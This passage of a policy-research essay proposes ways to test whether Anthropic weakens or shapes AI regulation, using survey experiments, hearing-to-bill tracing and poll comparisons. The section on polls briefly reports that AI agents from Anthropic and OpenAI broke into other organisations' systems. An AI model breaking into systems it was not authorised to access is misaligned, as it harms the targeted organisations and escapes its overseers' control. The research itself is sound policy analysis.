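Carpenter and Moss discuss a letter from 1892 in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter. Similarly, Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows what the company wanted in October 2026, but not that Congress did anything because of it.

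*Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the same book, adds that an industry and the public sometimes want the same thing. Wallach points out in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the data in the book's study of transport rules could not separate illegitimate capture from "business winning arguments legitimately". He also thinks the three-part standard is exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is.

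SB 1047 comes closest to meeting this standard. The sponsor accepted many of the amendments Anthropic had asked for, so there was both deliberate action and a change in the text. But whether the change went against the public interest depends on whether the original bill was workable, and the two sides disagreed about that.

The critics' stories need a slightly different standard because none of them requires intent. They also concern whether rules are weaker or less likely, which is easier to establish than whether the public is worse off. Testing them still requires showing that the company made a difference, which is the hardest part of the third requirement. The table gives each story a test that it could fail.

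| Story | Comparison | Outcome | Critics' prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust spillover | People who read about Anthropic's safety record, and people who read something unrelated | Perceived danger from other developers, and support for a bill | Both fall | Perceived danger from other developers holds steady or rises |
| Forestalling | People who learn that most developers have made a pledge, and people who learn of no pledge | Support for a bill | Falls | Support holds steady or rises |
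| Information capture | Hearings with and without a witness from Anthropic | Strength of the proposals that reach later bills | Falls | Independent experts' stronger proposals reach bills just as often |
| Commitment ceiling | Duties that companies had already promised, and duties that they had not | Which duties become law, and how strict they are | Laws stop at what companies promised | Laws often go further |

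### One experiment for two stories

One survey experiment could test both trust spillover and forestalling. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read about Anthropic's safety record, including its decision to restrict Claude Mythos. The other half would read an unrelated article of the same length. A second random draw would divide everyone into three groups. One group would read that Anthropic has agreed to use an outside auditor, another would read that most leading American developers have agreed to do so, and the third would read nothing about audits. Anthropic and five other companies signed the September accord, so both statements are true and the researchers would not have to deceive anyone.

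Participants would then rate how likely each of several developers is to release a dangerous model. They would also read a short description of the FRONTIER Act, without its sponsors' names, and rate their support from 0 to 100. Half would answer the question about the bill first, in case thinking about danger changes their answer.

Separate ratings for each developer can distinguish a halo effect, in which reading about Anthropic makes people less worried about OpenAI and Google as well, from a contrast effect, in which it makes them more worried about those companies. If the ratings show a contrast effect, the story is wrong for these participants, even if they now admire Anthropic.

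The size of the experiment depends on the smallest effect worth finding. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is a sensible target, because it was worth about 2 points out of 100 in the Walmart experiment, and a shift of that size could matter in a close vote. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With *d* at 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people in each group.

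Three audit groups of that size make 4,710 people. Half of them, 2,355, would read about Anthropic's safety record and half would not, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 between the two halves. If researchers found no difference, the margin of error would be about 0.07 in either direction, so they could rule out a fall of 0.1. With a much smaller sample, the margin would be too wide to rule that out.

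The two stories can also combine, if Anthropic's reputation leads people to treat its own pledge as evidence about every developer. Researchers could test this by checking whether news of Anthropic's audit lowers support for the bill more among people who have read about the company's safety record than among people who have not. Because this test compares two differences, it needs far more people, about 3,140 for each combination of texts. Dropping the group that learns about most developers would leave four combinations, for a total of 12,560 participants.

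Even a very large experiment would measure only the effect of reading a text that most participants would never otherwise have seen. Reputations also build up over years. Researchers could question the same people again a month later to see whether the effect lasts, but to allow for 30% dropping out, they would need to start with about 2,240 people in each group.

The researchers could also measure what people do, for instance by offering to send a letter about the bill to each participant's representative. Few people would accept, so small differences would be hard to detect. If 5% of one group and 4% of another sent a letter, the researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A study that large would still be worth the money, because campaigning depends on people who are willing to act.

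### Legislative staff

A survey of the public would largely miss information capture and the commitment ceiling, because both act mainly on legislative staff. An aide can remove a clause from a bill, while a voter who becomes slightly less keen on the bill has almost no effect on it. Staff also suggest witnesses, meet companies and tell legislators what is technically possible.

Too few congressional aides work on AI for an experiment like the one above. Congress has 535 voting members. If each office had one aide working on AI and a fifth of those aides took part, researchers would have 107 people, or about 53 in each of two groups. The smallest difference they could reliably detect would be 0.54 standard deviations, more than five times the target. Even if every office answered, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.24 standard deviations. Some aides would also decline because a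 leaked answer could embarrass their employer, and others might give the legislator's public position instead of their own.

State legislators would be better participants. There are more than 7,000 of them, and many already have to deal with AI legislation. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 AI-related bills had been introduced in state legislatures by March 2026. If a fifth of the legislators took part, a two-group experiment could detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. Asking each legislator to judge several bills would improve the precision.

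One useful experiment would give legislators and their staff the same short memo about a dangerous ability in AI models and a proposed remedy. Anthropic would have to agree to write the memo. Half of the readers would see Anthropic named as the source, and the rest only "a leading AI developer". Both descriptions would be accurate, so any difference in the response would come from the company's name. Critics predict that readers who see the name will accept the remedy more readily and ask fewer questions. If the name made no difference, or made readers more suspicious, that would count against the idea that readers give Anthropic's advice special treatment because of its reputation.

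### From testimony to bill text

Researchers could use the public record of congressional hearings to test information capture. They would list every witness at hearings on AI, along with each witness's employer, and score the strength of every proposal in the witnesses' written testimony. They would then search for those proposals in the bills and amendments that committee members introduced over the next two years.

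A language model could do some of this work. When Tran and colleagues used one to read public comments, it found about 90% of the sentences with citations that human readers had marked, but only 65% of the commenters' affiliations. That weakness matters less for hearings, where the official witness list usually gives each person's employer. People would still have to judge whether a clause in a bill expresses the same idea as a sentence in testimony. Two people should make each judgment separately, without knowing who made the proposal.

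Anyone testing these stories would also need to look for earlier versions of each idea. A senator who had already proposed outside audits did not get the idea from a witness who recommended them later. Some proposals have so many early supporters that nobody could trace them to a single source.

The main comparison is between bills that follow hearings with a witness from Anthropic and bills that follow hearings without one. If the critics are right, the first group should contain more of the company's proposals and fewer of the stronger ones that independent experts made. The July 2023 hearing went against this prediction, since the senators' outline included the academics' stronger measures, but one hearing is not enough to settle the matter.

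Because committees choose their own witnesses, Anthropic could also appear to have caused a preference that existed before it testified. Party control makes comparison even harder, because a Republican committee and a Democratic one would probably produce different bills whoever testified. Tran and colleagues cite research on congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited were used by both the Republican and Democratic sides.

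Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing committee members who attended the hearing with those on the same committee who did not. Some members are absent because of scheduling clashes that have little to do with AI. But members who skip a hearing may care less about the subject, and their aides may have watched it for them.

The larger obstacle is the small number of cases. Detecting even a fairly large difference (half a standard deviation) would take about 63 hearings of each kind, and Anthropic has testified to Congress far less often than that. State hearings would add more cases. But the critics' claim about displacement depends on which experts a committee considered and did not invite, and only the committee's staff could supply that list.

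Private meetings are harder to study than hearings and may matter more. They are easier to study in the European Parliament, because its members have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Researchers could check whether members who met Anthropic later proposed different amendments from party colleagues who did not. But the records don't include what anyone said, and members who seek out the company may already agree with it.

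### Dating each duty

To test the commitment ceiling, researchers would find when each duty first appeared in a developer's policy and when it first appeared in a bill, then follow it through every later draft. If a duty became law before any developer had promised it, company promises did not limit the law in that case. If lawmakers repeatedly kept only the duties developers had promised and dropped the rest, the critics' case would be stronger.

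When a law matches a company's promise, its earlier drafts are the best evidence. If the sponsor lowered a stricter requirement to the promised level after the company made its promise, that supports the critics, particularly if the sponsor cited the promise. If the sponsor raised a weaker requirement to that level, that counts against the critics.

Comparing jurisdictions gives another test. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union could all read the same company policies. If these policies set a limit on how strict the laws could be, the laws should cluster at or below it. Differences in strictness must have another cause, such as a governor's preferences or stronger opposition from industry.

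The comparison is weaker than it would be with four independent laws, because New York and Illinois both borrowed from California, which makes the three states closer to one case than to three. The many state bills on other AI subjects could provide more data. Many of this year's bills aim to protect consumers and minors, according to the Atlantic Council. Researchers could check whether duties in those bills pass more often when a company has already promised them, although opponents may fight chatbot rules less hard than rules for frontier models.

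Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February 2026 provides another test. If the company's promises set a ceiling on what legislators ask for, legislators should have asked for less afterward. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced that July, would let the government suspend a dangerous model. This is only weak evidence against the ceiling, because Claude Mythos had alarmed people in the meantime, and by June Anthropic was asking for government power to block models.

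An experiment with state legislators could isolate the effect of a promise. All of them would say how often a large developer should undergo an outside audit, but half would first read that Anthropic had promised a yearly review of its procedures. If promises act as a ceiling on what legislators ask for, fewer in this half than in the other should want audits more than once a year. If as many or more did, that would count against the critics.

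### Polls before and after the news

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 could serve as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that changes one possible cause while leaving the others much the same. If the company's reputation had been calming people, the news should have made them trust Anthropic less, worry more about the industry and want stricter rules.

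But the company's dispute with the Pentagon peaked the same week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Amodei relaxed safeguards on military use. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, found no clear link between this ultimatum and the new policy, but anyone following the company would have heard about both. Three days after the policy change, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the next day the United States struck Iran.

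The dispute probably improved Anthropic's reputation just as the broken promise was damaging it. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time that week, according to Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). People were also deleting ChatGPT in large numbers after OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal (Semafor, *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift*, 2026). A poll that found no change in trust could therefore mean that the two events cancelled out or that the public ignored both. Downloads can't settle this either, because some of the growth came earlier. Daily sign-ups for Claude had already tripled since November, according to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026).

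Few people may have noticed that the promise was gone. If 10% of the public heard about it and their support for regulation rose by 0.1 standard deviations, average support across everyone would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would require surveying about 157,000 people before the news and another 157,000 after it. Researchers would do better to survey the same people twice and focus on those who follow AI news.

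The July disclosure is even harder to use as a test. Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, which made it look careless but also candid, so the disclosure could have hurt or helped its reputation. Someone who wanted stricter rules after reading about the intrusions may have been alarmed by what AI agents can do and had no opinion of Anthropic. The disclosure's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events in July, when OpenAI's agents were involved in an intrusion, Illinois enacted its law and House members introduced the FRONTIER Act.

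Comparing opinion in February with opinion in July would not help, because just as much happened in the months between. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) gives a timeline of the company's first half of the year, from a 19,000-word essay of warnings to a White House shutdown. In June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access to both models. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government to a way around the models' safeguards.

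Existing polls were taken too far apart to separate the effects of these events. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025. The rise fits the prediction that a damaged reputation increases demand for regulation, but it fits almost any other explanation equally well, including the intrusions, job losses and an election campaign in which AI was an issue.

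Other polls have no earlier figure for comparison. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other risk reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The summer's intrusions may well have contributed, but without a June figure for the same question, nobody can say by how much. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September poll of 2,051 adults, who tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. The poll came only days after the heads of several AI companies had called for more oversight. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports another majority for regulation, but from a survey that also covered data centers.

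Anthropic has the best baseline because its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans predates both events and is part of a series. A second survey of that size could detect a change of well under one percentage point in the share who trust AI companies, which was 15%, but it couldn't show what caused the change.

A better study would track the same people's trust over time in Anthropic, in other AI developers and in technology companies that don't develop frontier models. If trust in all of them fell together, news about Anthropic would be an unlikely cause. If trust in Anthropic fell first, and trust in other developers fell afterwards only among people who had heard the news, that would support the spillover explanation.

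Researchers could plan a test around the September accord, whose deadlines for outside auditors and minimum standards fall at the end of December and the end of January. They could publish their predictions, then question officials and campaigners before and after each deadline. If forestalling works, support for a strong bill should fall among people who learn that the companies kept to the schedule. But a new Congress takes office between the two deadlines, so a shift in support in January could come from the change of majority instead.

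### Which stories are easiest to test

1. Forestalling is the easiest. Researchers can tell people about a real pledge, vary how many companies joined it and measure support for a law. Malhotra and colleagues have already done this for environmental rules, with voters, activists and officials.
2. Trust spillover can use the same kind of experiment, but a short text is a poor substitute for a reputation that took years to build. A weak result would leave open whether longer exposure has a larger effect.
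3. The commitment ceiling has good written evidence, since company policies, bills and amendments are mostly public and dated. The difficulty is that few legislatures have passed frontier AI laws, and those that did copied from one another.
4. Information capture is the hardest. Much of the influence would take place in private, committees choose their own witnesses, and there are few hearings to compare.

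A story isn't more or less likely to be true because it is easy to test. Researchers will probably produce more evidence on voters than on congressional aides because voters are easier to recruit. If several surveys of the public find no effect, company lobbyists could cite them as proof that labs known for safety don't weaken legislation, even though the surveys would not have covered the people who write it.

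Some evidence is also missing because researchers don't have access to it. Anthropic could publish the proposals it sends to legislators, and committees could publish the drafts they receive from companies. Either step would make information capture much easier to study, because researchers could compare a company's wording with a bill without waiting for a leak.

### One company and one history

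None of these tests would show whether American law is stronger or weaker because Anthropic exists, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the company. Researchers testing a new medicine can compare many patients who took it with many who did not, but there is no second AI industry in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI to compare with this one.

Comparing places doesn't help either, because the company's models, publications and reputation reach legislators everywhere. Researchers could look at other industries with a firm known for caution, such as Volvo in cars, but those industries differ from AI in so many ways that the comparison would be suggestive at best.

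Adding up the separate effects might not show whether Anthropic weakened or strengthened the law overall. If studies found that trust spillover made the law 1 point weaker, information capture made it 1 point weaker, and Anthropic's example to other companies made it 2 points stronger, the total would be zero. But if each estimate could be wrong by 1 point in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from −3 to +3. The total would also leave out the effect of Anthropic's competition on how fast other developers moved, and any ways the effects strengthen or weaken one another.

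Some versions of the critics' argument could explain any outcome. If Congress passes nothing, critics can say that voluntary action forestalled a law. If it passes a weak law, they can say that company commitments limited what the law required. If it passes a strict one, they can say that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. Each explanation could be right in some cases, but someone who accepts whichever one fits has not predicted anything. Carpenter and Moss quote a similar warning from the economist Roger Noll, who wrote that every regulation leaves some people better off, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find them.

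A theory that predicts different results in different conditions can still be tested if its supporters specify those conditions beforehand. For example, they might predict that support for a law will fall when most developers make a pledge but not when only one does. For the test to be fair, they would have to decide before seeing the result whether six companies count as most of the industry.

Critics could make a similar commitment about the next version of the FRONTIER Act. They might predict that if Anthropic testifies, the committee will remove the government's power to suspend a model by emergency order and require it to go to court first, as the company's draft does. If Anthropic testified and the committee kept the emergency power, the critics would have been wrong about that bill. Anthropic's defenders should have to make predictions too, since they can just as easily credit the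 company with every law that passes and blame its competitors for every one that fails.
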